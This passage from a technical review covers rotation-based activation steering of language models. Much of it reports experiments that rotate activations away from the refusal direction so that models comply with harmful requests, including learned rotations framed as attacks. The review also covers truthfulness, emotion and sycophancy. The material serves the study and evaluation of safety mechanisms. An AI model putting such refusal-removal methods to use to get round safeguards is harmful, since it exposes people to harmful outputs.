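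They then moved activations in eight middle layers by a fixed distance, by rescaling them or rotating them in a random direction. For an activation of norm 20, a distance of 5 means making it 25% longer or shorter, or turning it by about 14°. Rescaling at this distance roughly doubled the model's perplexity, while rotation multiplied it by about 43. But rescaling did more damage to subject-verb agreement, even though direction was far more informative about grammatical categories. On a test of whether the model preferred sentences in which subject and verb agree, rescaling lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9%.

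Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm helps encode how deeply a word is nested in the structure of a sentence. They found a correlation of only 0.14 between the two, so nesting depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in norms. Rescaling an activation also changes the weight of every later update, which could have caused the damage even if the norm held no grammatical information.

The experiment also differs from steering in ways that limit the comparison. Vardhan and Teja chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten activations, but a strong addition usually lengthens them. They also rotated activations in random directions instead of along a direction chosen for its effect on behavior, as steering does.

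The effect on perplexity also varied between models. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm like the models in most steering experiments, small changes in norm harmed next-token prediction about five times as much as rotations of the same size. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization explains the difference from Pythia, where the result was reversed, but the two models differ in other ways too, and the study didn't compare models that differed only in normalization.

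## Experiments on refusal

Most of the evidence about how Angular Steering and the methods that followed it affect model behavior comes from experiments on refusal. Researchers rotate activations away from the refusal direction and check whether the model starts to answer harmful requests while still writing coherent text.

### Refusal and compliance around the circle

Vu and Nguyen tested the adaptive method on 104 harmful prompts that they had not used to build the steering planes. They tested target angles around the full circle in six chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: three from the Qwen2.5 family, two from Llama 3 and one from Gemma 2.

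Each model refused most often on one arc of the circle and complied most often on the opposite arc. Both effects were strongest near the middle of their arcs and faded toward the edges. In five of the six models, refusals were the most common response on the refusal arc. As the angle moved away from that arc, harmless redirections became more common, followed by reluctant and then direct answers. Gemma-2-9B-IT followed the same trend but responded least to the rotation.

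In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked for a hoax website. At a target angle θ of 20° the model refused, and at 300° it declined but described a website that would teach people to spot misinformation. At 100° it hedged before offering a fictional example, and at 200° it complied readily. The component along the refusal direction is proportional to cos θ, which is 0.94 at 20°, 0.50 at 300°, −0.17 at 100° and −0.94 at 200°. The replies became more compliant as this component fell, so one axis can explain their order. Comparing replies at θ and 360° − θ, where this component is the same, would show whether the second axis also affects them.

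### The random-plane control

When both axes of the plane were random, refusal hardly changed in any model but one, which Vu and Nguyen take as evidence that steering needs axes that match the behavior. But this control also turns activations much less than the real plane does. In a space of n dimensions, a random plane contains on average only 2/n of an activation's squared length. For n = 3,584, the part of the activation in the plane is about 2.4% as long as the whole activation, so no rotation in the plane could turn the whole activation by more than about 2.7°. Turns this small might not affect refusal even if the plane's axes matched the behavior.

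The exception, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, broke down under this control even though the rotations preserved the norm of every edited vector and were probably small. The damage may have built up because the method edits the input of every block.

### What the gate contributes

Vu and Nguyen also tested the steered models on reduced versions of six knowledge, reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, with 100 questions each. Apart from the drop in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy stayed close to the unsteered level at every rotation angle and often rose above it. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so the small gains may be noise.

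Benchmark questions are harmless, and in the middle layers the gate leaves most activations from harmless prompts unchanged. Accuracy may therefore have stayed stable because the gate rarely applied the rotation, in which case these scores are weak evidence about the effect of rotation itself. Counting the activations that the gate selected during the benchmarks would help determine whether this happened.

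Without the gate, rotation often made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct incoherent over a wide range of angles, though the four models with 7 billion or more parameters still wrote coherent text at every angle. Refusal phrases appeared at random in the two smaller models' replies, in various languages for Llama and mainly in Chinese for Qwen, although the prompts were in English. Qwen's perplexity stayed well above the unsteered level over more than half of the circle. Llama's perplexity stayed closer to the unsteered level, which Vu and Nguyen connect with its continued refusals in other languages. Matching replies against a list of English refusal phrases would miss those refusals and could make the ungated method look more effective than it was.

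The gate lowered perplexity and made it more stable in both models. The gated and ungated methods both preserve the norm, so norm preservation can't explain why only the gated method kept the small models coherent. Vu and Nguyen suggest that small models have limited capacity, so several features become entangled in the steering plane. The gate may also help because it edits fewer activations. Skipping the same number of activations at random would show whether it matters which ones the method skips.

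### The comparison with activation addition

Vu and Nguyen compared rotation with addition and ablation by steering all layers with each method, tuning the rotation angle and the strength of addition. The table lists the harmful-response rates, measured with the HarmBench classifier.

| Model | Unsteered | Adaptive rotation | Addition | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 20.2% |
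| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1.9% | 72.1% | 72.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.0% | 72.1% | 72.1% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.8% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 1.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.0% |

Rotation and addition have identical scores in all six models, and neither left any stock refusal phrases. The Llama Guard 3 scores also match in four models. In the other two, the classifier flagged one or two more of the 104 replies under rotation, so the two methods can't always have produced the same text.

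In this experiment, all methods worked in the plane of the activation and the concept direction, where addition followed by rescaling is a rotation, so the replies should have been similar if tuning brought activations to similar angles. Exact ties in all six models are still surprising, because addition turns each token by a different amount, while the rotation method brings every selected token to the same angle. Vu and Nguyen don't comment on the ties.

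The paper concludes that rotation performs as well as existing methods or better. In the comparison with addition, rotation removed refusals as effectively as well-tuned addition but no better, so its practical advantage here was easier tuning. The comparison left out the fixed plane that defines Angular Steering and didn't measure whether addition damaged the text, so it can't show that preserving the norm helped.

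Rotating Gemma's activations in the fixed plane had only a weak effect, but its harmful-response rate reached 62.5% when each activation was rotated in its own plane. The component of Gemma's activations that lies in the fixed plane may be too small for rotation to change them much. Measuring the length of that component would test this.

Ablation did much worse here than in the work of Arditi and colleagues, who used it to remove refusal from all the models they studied. It left the number of stock refusals unchanged in both Llama models, and Gemma refused every prompt. Vu and Nguyen chose the direction without testing its effect on behavior, which may have put ablation at a disadvantage.

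### Selective Steering

Dang and Ngo argue that small models break down because Angular Steering edits layers in which the refusal direction carries little information. Their method, Selective Steering, therefore applies its offset rotation only in layers where the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts have opposite signs along that direction. These are typically about half of the layers. The method has no gate for individual tokens.

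Dang and Ngo tested the method on eight chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used 416 harmful and 416 harmless prompts to build the plane and choose the layers, and 104 harmful prompts to test the result. The table gives the harmful-response rate from HarmBench at each method's best setting.

| Model | Addition | Ablation | Rotation, no gate | Adaptive rotation | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
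| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.2% | 54.8% | 70.2% | 76.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.7% | 53.8% | 82.7% | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.5% | 25.0% | 13.5% | 39.4% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0% | 52.9% | 51.0% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5% | 55.8% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 67.3% | 68.3% |

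Selective Steering had the highest or joint-highest rate in every model, but its lead over adaptive rotation was large only in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. In the other five models, the difference was at most three replies out of 104. The paper's headline 5.5-fold improvement is over ungated rotation in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The improvement over adaptive rotation in the same model is 1.9-fold.

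The ranking also depends on the classifier. For Qwen2.5-7B, a language model judge labeled 90.4% of the replies harmful under ungated rotation, 87.5% under adaptive rotation and 81.7% under Selective Steering. Dang and Ngo tried angles around the whole circle for each rotation method but evaluated addition and ablation at a single setting. Picking the best angle on the test prompts gives rotation an advantage.

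### Breakdown at a fixed norm

Selective Steering gained most in the models that broke down under the other rotation methods. Dang and Ngo measured repetition as the share of 4-grams (sequences of four words or tokens) that repeat earlier ones. Averaged over all angles, this share in Gemma-2-2B was 82% without the gate, 42% with it and 2% under Selective Steering. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 46%, 41% and 5%.

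With ungated rotation at its best angle for refusal, both Gemma models also scored 0% or 1% on all five benchmarks. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would usually score higher, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. With the gate, Gemma-2-9B stayed near its unsteered accuracy at the best angle, but Gemma-2-2B still fell from 70% to 8% on grade-school mathematics and from 54% to 13% on MMLU. All three rotation methods keep the norm fixed, so changes in norm can't explain these differences.

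For both Gemma models under ungated rotation, PolyGuard labeled 100% of the replies harmful, while HarmBench and the language-model judge labeled none of them harmful. Dang and Ngo inspected the replies and found that PolyGuard tends to flag repetitive or incoherent text as unsafe, so a collapsed model can look completely safe or completely unsafe depending on the classifier.

The collapse of Gemma-2-9B conflicts with the results of Vu and Nguyen, who found that the same model stayed coherent under ungated rotation at every angle. The two papers give the same formula, so their implementations probably differ in some other way. For example, Gemma 2 has extra normalization steps after each block, and an implementation that also rotated activations there would make a different edit. Given this conflict, the 0% scores can't be treated as a general result about ungated rotation in Gemma.

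Selective Steering had very good coherence scores, except for repetition in some models. Dang and Ngo treat a perplexity above 2 as a sign of breakdown and found none that high at any angle in any model. But repetitive text can still have low perplexity. In Llama-3.1-8B, Selective Steering produced more repetition on average (11%) than ungated rotation (10%) or adaptive rotation (6%), and in Gemma-2-9B it still produced 15%.

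The steered models' benchmark accuracy was almost the same as that of the unsteered models. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, all three Qwen models had identical scores with and without steering, even though the method rotates the activations of every token in about half of the layers. The high accuracy gives no sign that the models refused benchmark questions, which could happen if an offset large enough to move harmful prompts to the complying side also moved harmless ones to the refusing side. Testing the steered models on ordinary instructions would show whether they refuse harmless requests elsewhere.

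### An unexplained match in the addition results

Addition and ungated rotation have identical values in the table for every model, and they also have the same scores for phrase matching, PolyGuard and the language-model judge. Their benchmark scores match in six models but differ in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 68% under addition and 46% under ungated rotation.

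The appendix doesn't explain why the two columns match. Unlike in the comparison by Vu and Nguyen, the algebra does little to explain it, because ungated rotation works in the fixed plane and addition doesn't. Two collapsed models could both score zero, but that can't explain the match for the Llama models, which had high harmful-response rates. Both columns may come from the same set of replies. Until the match is explained, the addition results are not a reliable basis for comparing addition with rotation.

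### Where the gains of Selective Steering come from

Selective Steering differs from ungated Angular Steering in its choice of layers and its use of offset rotation. Dang and Ngo attribute its gains to the choice of layers and to norm preservation, but Angular Steering also preserves the norm. They tested variants of their method in three models, always using the angle that worked best for the full method. The table gives the harmful-response rates from HarmBench.

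| Rotation and layers | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset, selected layers (full method) | 74.0% | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| Offset, all layers | 30.8% | 54.8% | 27.9% |
| Offset, second half of the layers | 3.8% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Offset, first half of the layers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Offset, random half of the layers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Target, selected layers | 2.9% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

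The evidence for steering only selected layers is fairly strong. Applying offset rotation only to the selected layers, instead of all layers, raised the harmful-response rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. Stock refusals had almost disappeared in both cases, so many replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers when all layers were steered. Dang and Ngo report that steering every layer of small models leads to repetition and foreign-language text. Steering the extra layers therefore seems to damage the output, even though the activation norm stays fixed there too. Part of the gap may come from the choice of angle, since rotating all layers might work better at a different angle.

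Rotating activations in a randomly chosen half of the layers had almost no effect on refusal. A likely reason is that the edit leaves the refusal signal in the residual stream, so every skipped block still receives it, and a random choice skips many of the blocks where the signal is strong.

Offset rotation may also help. With all layers steered, the offset version reached 30.8%, 54.8% and 27.9% in the three models, compared with 13.5%, 51.0% and 0.0% for ungated rotation to a target. The offset version scored higher even though its angle hadn't been tuned for steering all layers. It keeps apart activations that rotation to a target would move to the same position in the plane, which may explain why it does less damage. But the figures come from two separate experiments, and the problem with Gemma may have lowered that model's score under the target version.

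The last row of the table exaggerates the advantage of offset rotation, because Dang and Ngo used the best offset angle as the target angle. Suppose activations from harmful prompts start at 300° in the plane and the model complies most readily when they are at 180°. The best offset is then 240°, but a target of 240° puts the activations 60° away from 180°. A fair comparison would tune the target angle separately.

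The replies also don't fit Dang and Ngo's explanation that target rotation failed because of distorted norms. Between 97% and 98% of them contained stock refusal phrases, and PolyGuard flagged at most 8% as unsafe, even though it tends to flag garbled text. The models seem to have kept refusing normally, which suggests that the target angle was wrong for compliance. The evidence therefore best supports the layer choice as a source of the gains. It gives some support to offset rotation, but none of the variants tests the effect of the norm.

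### Rotation in more than two dimensions

In August 2026, Bunin and colleagues compared planar rotation with their learned rotation in a larger subspace. They trained the learned rotation to make harmful answers more probable while penalizing changes in the model's output on harmless prompts. They tested it as an attack, to make a model answer harmful requests, and tested its reverse as a defense, to make the model refuse them.

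The comparison also included RDO, an additive method that learns its refusal direction by gradient descent. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model. The unsafe rates come from Llama Guard 3, and the perplexities are for the steered model on WikiText-2. The last row shows one of two versions of the learned rotation, which differ in how training updates the rotation matrix.

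| Method | Unsafe replies, attack | Perplexity, attack | Unsafe replies, defense | Perplexity, defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 52% | 26.4 | 52% | 26.4 |
| Angular Steering | 72% | 26.4 | 47% | 27.7 |
| Spherical Steering | 78% | 26.4 | 20% | 4,603 |
| RDO (addition) | 84% | 29.1 | 2% | 35.8 |
| Learned rotation in 35 dimensions | 90% | 29.2 | 1% | 24.5 |

The gap between the learned rotation and the other methods was wider in a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with strong safety training. Without steering, this model refused every harmful prompt. The learned rotation raised the rate of unsafe replies to 89%, while the other methods produced none. In Falcon3-7B-Base, which has no safety training, the learned rotation raised the rate from 73% to 92%, compared with 87% for Spherical Steering and 74% for Angular Steering.

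Spherical Steering shows most clearly that a model can break down even when the norm is kept fixed. As a defense, it raised perplexity from 26.4 to 4,603 in DeepSeek-R1-7B and from 9.5 to 1,008 in the Qwen model, which no longer produced sentences. Llama Guard labeled 43% of the Qwen model's output unsafe, although the unsteered model had refused every request. RDO can change the norm, but it caused much less damage and was a better defense in DeepSeek-R1-7B. The two methods use different directions and strengths, so this comparison doesn't show that addition is safer in general.

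Angular Steering kept outputs coherent in these tests but had weaker effects. Bunin and colleagues describe the attack on DeepSeek-R1-7B as a comparison at the same two layers, whereas Vu and Nguyen's full method rotates activations before every block. The low score may therefore understate what the full method can do.

Bunin and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions while steering all 28 layers of DeepSeek-R1-7B. They measured the result with a Llama Guard score from 1 (safe) to 4 (unsafe). The unsteered model scored 2.62. A learned rotation in two dimensions had almost no effect, with attack scores of 2.58 and 2.65 for the two versions. With 20 to 35 dimensions, both versions scored above 3.6, and adding more, up to 300, did not raise the scores further. Even 35 dimensions are less than 1% of the 3,584 in each activation.

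Two dimensions may still be enough to control refusal. In the same paper, Angular Steering also uses two dimensions, and it scored 3.21 in the attack on this model, so a useful plane exists and training failed to find it. One possible reason is that the rotation matrix starts as the identity. The edit then changes nothing in any plane, so training initially gets no signal about which plane to choose. If the initial plane contains little of each activation, even a large rotation within it has little effect. Starting training from Angular Steering's plane would be a fairer test of what two dimensions can do.

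The learned rotation reached its full effect with only two layers near the middle of the network, while Dang and Ngo had almost no success with a random half of the layers. The location of the edit may explain the difference, as may the choice of layers. Bunin and colleagues rotate the residual stream itself, so the change carries over to later layers without further edits.

### Several refusal directions

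A single steering plane may also be too narrow if different kinds of refusal have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* examines eleven categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each category had its own difference-of-means direction. Many pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular.

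Yet adding any of these directions had a similar effect on how often the models refused. At high strength, Gemma refused at least 98% of harmful prompts and 88% of harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. Differences between directions would be hard to see at rates this close to the maximum, but most directions also had similar effects at lower strengths. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. For example, the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for professional advice produced disclaimers.

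Geometry helps explain how distinct directions can have such similar effects. If eleven unit vectors all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, each has a cosine of about 0.74 with their average. Moving an activation along any one of them therefore also moves it substantially along the direction they share. The paper found a similar overlap with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For one layer of Gemma, it listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal in each of the eleven categories, and 517 features appeared in every list.

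The directions differed more in their effects when removed than when added. Gemma normally refused half of the harmful prompts in the test set. Ablating a direction from one of the seven safety-related categories lowered this rate from 50% to between 0% and 15%. Ablating a direction from one of the other four categories, such as incomplete or unsupported requests, left it between 34% and 45%. Llama still refused many harmful prompts whichever direction was ablated, which suggests that it has several mechanisms for refusal.

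These results are compatible with the success of planar rotation on harmful prompts, because the safety-related directions overlap heavily. For example, the directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92. But a plane built from harmful requests might not control other kinds of refusal, and the tests of Angular Steering, Selective Steering and the learned rotation measured refusal only on harmful prompts.

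The second axis of Angular Steering comes from differences between layers for the same set of prompts, so it doesn't address this problem. A plane could instead combine a safety direction with the direction for incomplete requests. The angle might then determine both whether the model refuses and which kind of refusal it gives. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested only addition and ablation, so it remains unknown whether rotation in such a plane would work.

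## Experiments on truthfulness, emotion, sycophancy and other behaviors

On multiple-choice tests of truthfulness, rotation has raised models' scores much more than addition. The gains are smaller when the models write their own answers, and a strong rotation can make those answers useless even though it keeps the activation's norm fixed. Researchers have also tested rotation on bias, ethics, toxicity, emotional tone, human values and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

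### Truthfulness under pseudo-rotation

In 2024, Pham and Nguyen tested Householder pseudo-rotation on 409 TruthfulQA questions held back from training. The table gives accuracy on questions with one correct answer, with standard errors of about 2.3 to 2.5 points. A model's choice is the answer option to which it assigns the highest probability. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights on the same training examples. Learned addition uses a neural network to predict a separate vector to add to each activation.

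| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.6% | 36.4% | 54.3% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 29.1% | 38.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned addition | 33.7% | 29.3% | 50.6% |
| ITI (addition) | 33.7% | 39.9% | not tested |
| Reflection only | 30.1% | 35.9% | 53.8% |
| Full pseudo-rotation | 51.8% | 52.3% | 55.0% |

With pseudo-rotation, Llama 2 answered 91 more questions correctly and Llama 3 answered 65 more, but Mistral answered only three more, which is well within the standard error. On a second version of the test, which allows several correct answers per question, Mistral's score rose from 67.5% to 72.1%, a gain of about twice the standard error of either score.

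Reflection alone preserves the norm as exactly as the full method does but produced almost no improvement, so norm preservation can't be what makes the full method effective. Accuracy was highest with five edited layers and, despite norm preservation, fell as Pham and Nguyen edited more, dropping below the unsteered level in Mistral. They attribute the decline partly to errors that build up because the probes are imperfect.

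Learned addition is the closest additive counterpart to pseudo-rotation, since both use a network to fit the edit to each activation. But its network must predict thousands of numbers, while pseudo-rotation's network predicts only a single angle. Learned addition's poor results may be due to this harder task rather than the change in norm.

The three models started up to 25 points apart but finished within about three points of one another, possibly because the final score depends mainly on how well the probes separate correct from incorrect answers. As the model processes an option's text to score it, the gate can rotate the activations that the probe classifies as untruthful. If this makes the following words harder to predict, incorrect options lose probability and accuracy rises, even if the rotation only damages those activations. Rotating the same activations by the same angles in random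 directions would test this.

Pseudo-rotation improved free-form answers much less than multiple-choice answers. Pham and Nguyen scored the free-form answers by whether their wording was closer to a correct reference answer than to an incorrect one. Pseudo-rotation raised this score from 38.4% to 42.3% in Llama 2, a gain of 16 questions, and from 43.3% to 44.7% in Llama 3, a gain of 6. In Llama 2, ITI at its recommended strength of 15 scored 41.6%, within three questions of pseudo-rotation.

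### The comparison of perplexity with ITI

Pham and Nguyen also compared how the two methods affect a model's ability to predict ordinary text. The table gives word-level perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 13.71 | 11.95 |
| ITI, α = 15 | 14.20 | 17.05 |
| ITI, α = 50 | 133.7 | 4,303 |
| Pseudo-rotation | 13.72 | 11.96 |

The contrast between 13.7 and 133.7 is weaker evidence for rotation than it appears, because α = 50 is more than three times ITI's recommended strength. At α = 15, perplexity rose by only 4% for Llama 2, but by 43% for Llama 3.

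The gate makes even this comparison hard to interpret. ITI edits every token, whereas the gate and angle network of pseudo-rotation may make little or no change to most tokens in an encyclopedia article. The results suggest this, since pseudo-rotation changed whether Llama 2 answered correctly on 35% of TruthfulQA questions but raised its WikiText perplexity by only 0.1%.

The result shows that pseudo-rotation barely disturbs ordinary text, which is useful in practice, but not that a model stays fluent when the method rotates its activations. Pham and Nguyen could have checked this by counting the edited tokens, removing the gate, or giving ITI the same gate.

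The problem also affects gated rotation more generally. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) set the strength of its gated rotations so that they had equal effects on neutral text, but some directions still received larger edits than others on the task texts because the gate opened by different amounts. A test of side effects on neutral text can therefore understate how strongly a method edits the task texts. Matched comparisons are needed to separate the effect of rotation from that of the gate or the angle. Aparin and Gaintseva ran such comparisons for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, and *GGSS* (2026) ran them for bias in models that process images and text.

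### Bias, ethics and toxicity

Pham and Nguyen tested pseudo-rotation on three more multiple-choice datasets: BBQ for social bias, Simple Ethical Questions for ethics, and ToxiGen for toxicity. The table gives accuracy before and after steering.

| Model | Bias | Ethics | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 33.3% → 38.4% | 21.7% → 60.9% | 51.4% → 52.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.4% → 67.1% | 47.8% → 52.2% | 45.3% → 46.8% |
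| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 61.6% → 73.2% | 69.6% → 87.0% | 55.0% → 61.6% |

All nine scores rose, but the ethics test set probably had only 23 questions, since all six ethics scores are multiples of 1/23. If so, steering corrected a net nine answers in Llama 2, one in Llama 3 and four in Mistral. An accuracy near 50% on 23 questions has a standard error of about ten points, so only the gain in Llama 2 is clearly larger than chance would produce.

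These tests compare pseudo-rotation only with the unsteered models, so they don't show whether addition would have done as well. The models also wrote no text of their own. A higher score on ToxiGen therefore doesn't show that a model writes less toxic text, although Pham and Nguyen interpret it that way.

### Spherical Steering and free-form answers

You et al. presented Spherical Steering at ICML in 2026 and tested it more thoroughly on free-form answers. They divided TruthfulQA into two halves and tested on each half using prototypes built from the other. Two judge models labeled whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. They prompted the steered models to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Under TruthfulQA's scoring, that reply is truthful but uninformative.

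The table compares Spherical Steering with ITI, contrastive activation addition (CAA) and a prompt with five example answers. The last column is the product of the two before it, which You and colleagues use as their main measure of answer quality.

| Model and method | Multiple choice | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | | | | |
| Unsteered | 34.2% | 82.3% | 58.6% | 48.2% |
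| Five examples | 38.3% | 89.2% | 43.7% | 38.9% |
| ITI | 37.7% | 89.7% | 45.0% | 40.3% |
| CAA | 36.0% | 84.6% | 58.7% | 49.7% |
| Spherical Steering | 50.0% | 82.1% | 66.6% | 54.6% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | | | | |
| Unsteered | 35.9% | 83.7% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| Five examples | 43.3% | 78.4% | 98.0% | 76.9% |
| ITI | 40.2% | 99.6% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| CAA | 40.2% | 99.0% | 68.6% | 68.0% |
| Spherical Steering | 48.7% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 77.8% |

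Spherical Steering had the highest multiple-choice accuracy and the highest product in both models. In Llama, multiple-choice accuracy rose by 16 points, but the share of truthful free-form answers did not increase, and the product rose only because more answers were informative. In Qwen, multiple-choice accuracy rose by 13 points and the share of truthful free-form answers by about four. As with pseudo-rotation, gains in multiple-choice accuracy greatly overstate gains in the truthfulness of a model's own answers.

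You et al. argue that ITI and CAA consistently lower the product, and that this trade-off is inherent to methods that change the norm. But CAA raised the product slightly in Llama, and SADI, another baseline, which rescales attention head outputs, raised it more, to 51.2%.

### Strong rotation at a fixed norm

Another experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence against this explanation. You et al. varied α, the largest fraction of the arc an activation can cover, at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model without instruction training.

 

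| Strength α | Multiple choice | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% | 36.2% |
| 0.4 | 32.4% | 48.8% | 96.5% | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.6 | 37.1% | 75.4% | 71.6% | 54.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 93.6% | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

At full strength, the model gave an informative answer to fewer than one question in eight, even though every edit preserved the norm. Sufficiently strong rotation thus produces the same trade-off as addition. Multiple-choice accuracy kept rising throughout, so it could not be used to detect that the free-form answers had become nearly useless.

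The scores don't show whether the model produced gibberish. It may have declined to comment on most questions, which would fit the high share of truthful answers. Either way, keeping the norm fixed did not keep the output useful. The gate didn't prevent the decline either, although it had kept the product stable at the same strength in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two tests used different models and gate thresholds, so it's unclear which caused the different results.

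Dalili and colleagues found a similar pattern with COBRAS, which also preserves the norm. Without its gate, the method raised the share of truthful answers in Falcon-7B from 32.1% to between 55.9% and 60.5%, depending on the number of steps, but lowered the share of informative answers from 96.5% to between 73.7% and 80.4%. A single step gave the most truthful answers and the fewest informative ones.

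Multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones can overstate how many answers are both, because the product ignores how the two properties overlap. With a single step, the product would be about 45%, but Dalili and colleagues report a combined score of 37.3%, apparently because they count only answers that are both truthful and informative. As an extreme example, if a model declines to comment on half of the questions and answers the other half informatively but falsely, half of its replies are truthful and half are informative. The product is then 25%, even though no reply is both. The products reported for Spherical Steering, ITI and CAA may all be too high for this reason.

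Spreading the rotation over several layers may reduce the trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, You and colleagues found that steering three layers instead of one raised the share of informative answers from 62.9% to 92.7%, while the share of truthful answers fell only from 82.9% to 80.3%. With four or five layers, both multiple-choice accuracy and the product of the two shares declined again. Adding five examples to the prompt raised multiple-choice accuracy to 52.4%, but the product was 42.8%, lower than with rotation alone.

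### Spherical Steering on other benchmarks

You et al. also tested the Llama model on five other multiple-choice benchmarks, using training examples from each. Spherical Steering scored 95% on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and led the best competing method by 11 points, although the test had only 100 questions. On StoryCloze, which asks for the most sensible ending to a story, it scored 89.1% and led by 10 points. Its lead was at most 1.4 points on the remaining three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning.

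To explain these results, You and colleagues measured effective rank, which indicates how many directions a set of activations spreads over. Strong steering lowers it by pushing the activations toward one direction. The researchers steered layer 14 at ten strengths with ungated rotation and with CAA. Where both methods had lowered the effective rank by about 50, multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with rotation than with CAA.

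This is better evidence for rotation than the main comparison, because it removes the gate and matches the two methods on a measure of side effects. Multiplying all activations by one number doesn't change the effective rank, so if the activations had equal norms, edits that lowered the rank equally should also turn them about equally far. But a few tokens with very large norms, such as the first token of a prompt, could distort the measure, and the two methods would affect them differently, so the accuracy gap can't be attributed to the norm with confidence.

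### Emotion

Vu and Nguyen tested whether Angular Steering could control the emotional tone of a model's replies. They built one steering plane for sadness and happiness and another for anger and calmness, then generated replies to instructions from the Alpaca dataset at rotation angles 10° apart. EmoLLM, a language model trained to recognize emotions, rated how strongly each reply expressed the target emotion.

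The happiness score was low at 0° and rose gradually until 140°. It fell between 290° and 310° and stayed low for the rest of the circle. The anger score was high from 0° to 50°, fell between 60° and 120°, stayed low until 180° and then gradually rose again. When asked how it was feeling at 0° in the first plane, the model replied, "nothing left to feel anymore. just numb." At 230° it described itself as full of joy. In the second plane, its replies were furious at 0°, frustrated at 90° and calm at 140°.

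These results suggest that the second axis of the plane also affects emotion. If only the component along the concept direction mattered, the scores would be symmetrical around 180°. The happiness score stopped rising at 140°, so it would have begun to fall at about 220°, but Vu and Nguyen report that it fell at 290°. The best angle for happiness may therefore lie well past 180°, which fits their argument that searching the whole circle can compensate for an imperfect concept direction.

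The experiment is less informative about coherence. Vu and Nguyen don't name the steered model or give the number of prompts, and they don't compare the method with addition or an unsteered baseline. The sample replies are fluent, but some drift away from the question. At 100° in the happiness plane, the model described sunshine, leaves and birds but not how it felt. An emotion classifier could still rate such a reply highly.

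### Sycophancy

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether steering could make models more or less sycophantic by a controlled amount. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT on three datasets in which a user states an opinion that may be wrong, and classified each reply as honest, sycophantic or neither.

The table gives the largest changes each method produced in either direction, in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) between the strength setting and the outcome, which is +1 if the outcome always rises with the setting and −1 if it always falls. Conceptor steering multiplies activations by a matrix, and PCA-guided Activation Scaling (PAS) is the method Chen and colleagues propose.

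| Method | Honesty up | Honesty down | Sycophancy down | Sycophancy up | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular Steering | 2.2 | 11.8 | 2.0 | 13.2 | −0.29 |
| CAA (addition) | 8.2 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 | −0.12 |
| Conceptor steering | 4.0 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 5.6 | −0.23 |
| Examples in the prompt | 11.7 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 5.0 | +0.46 |
| PAS | 13.5 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 14.5 | +0.92 |

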